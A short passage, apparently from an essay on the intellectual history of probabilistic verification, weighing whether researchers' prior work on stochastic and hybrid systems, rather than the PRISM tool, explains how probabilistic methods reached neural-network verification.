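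The researchers' backgrounds may explain more. Laurenti had studied random molecular systems, and Abate had worked on systems that combine continuous movement, discrete events and chance. Both co-wrote a 2019 paper with Kwiatkowska and Luca Cardelli on designing controllers for such systems, which Wicker and colleagues cite. These researchers could have brought probabilistic methods to neural networks without using PRISM. But this explanation is not fully separate from PRISM's influence, since a group known for probabilistic verification was likely to attract people with that training.
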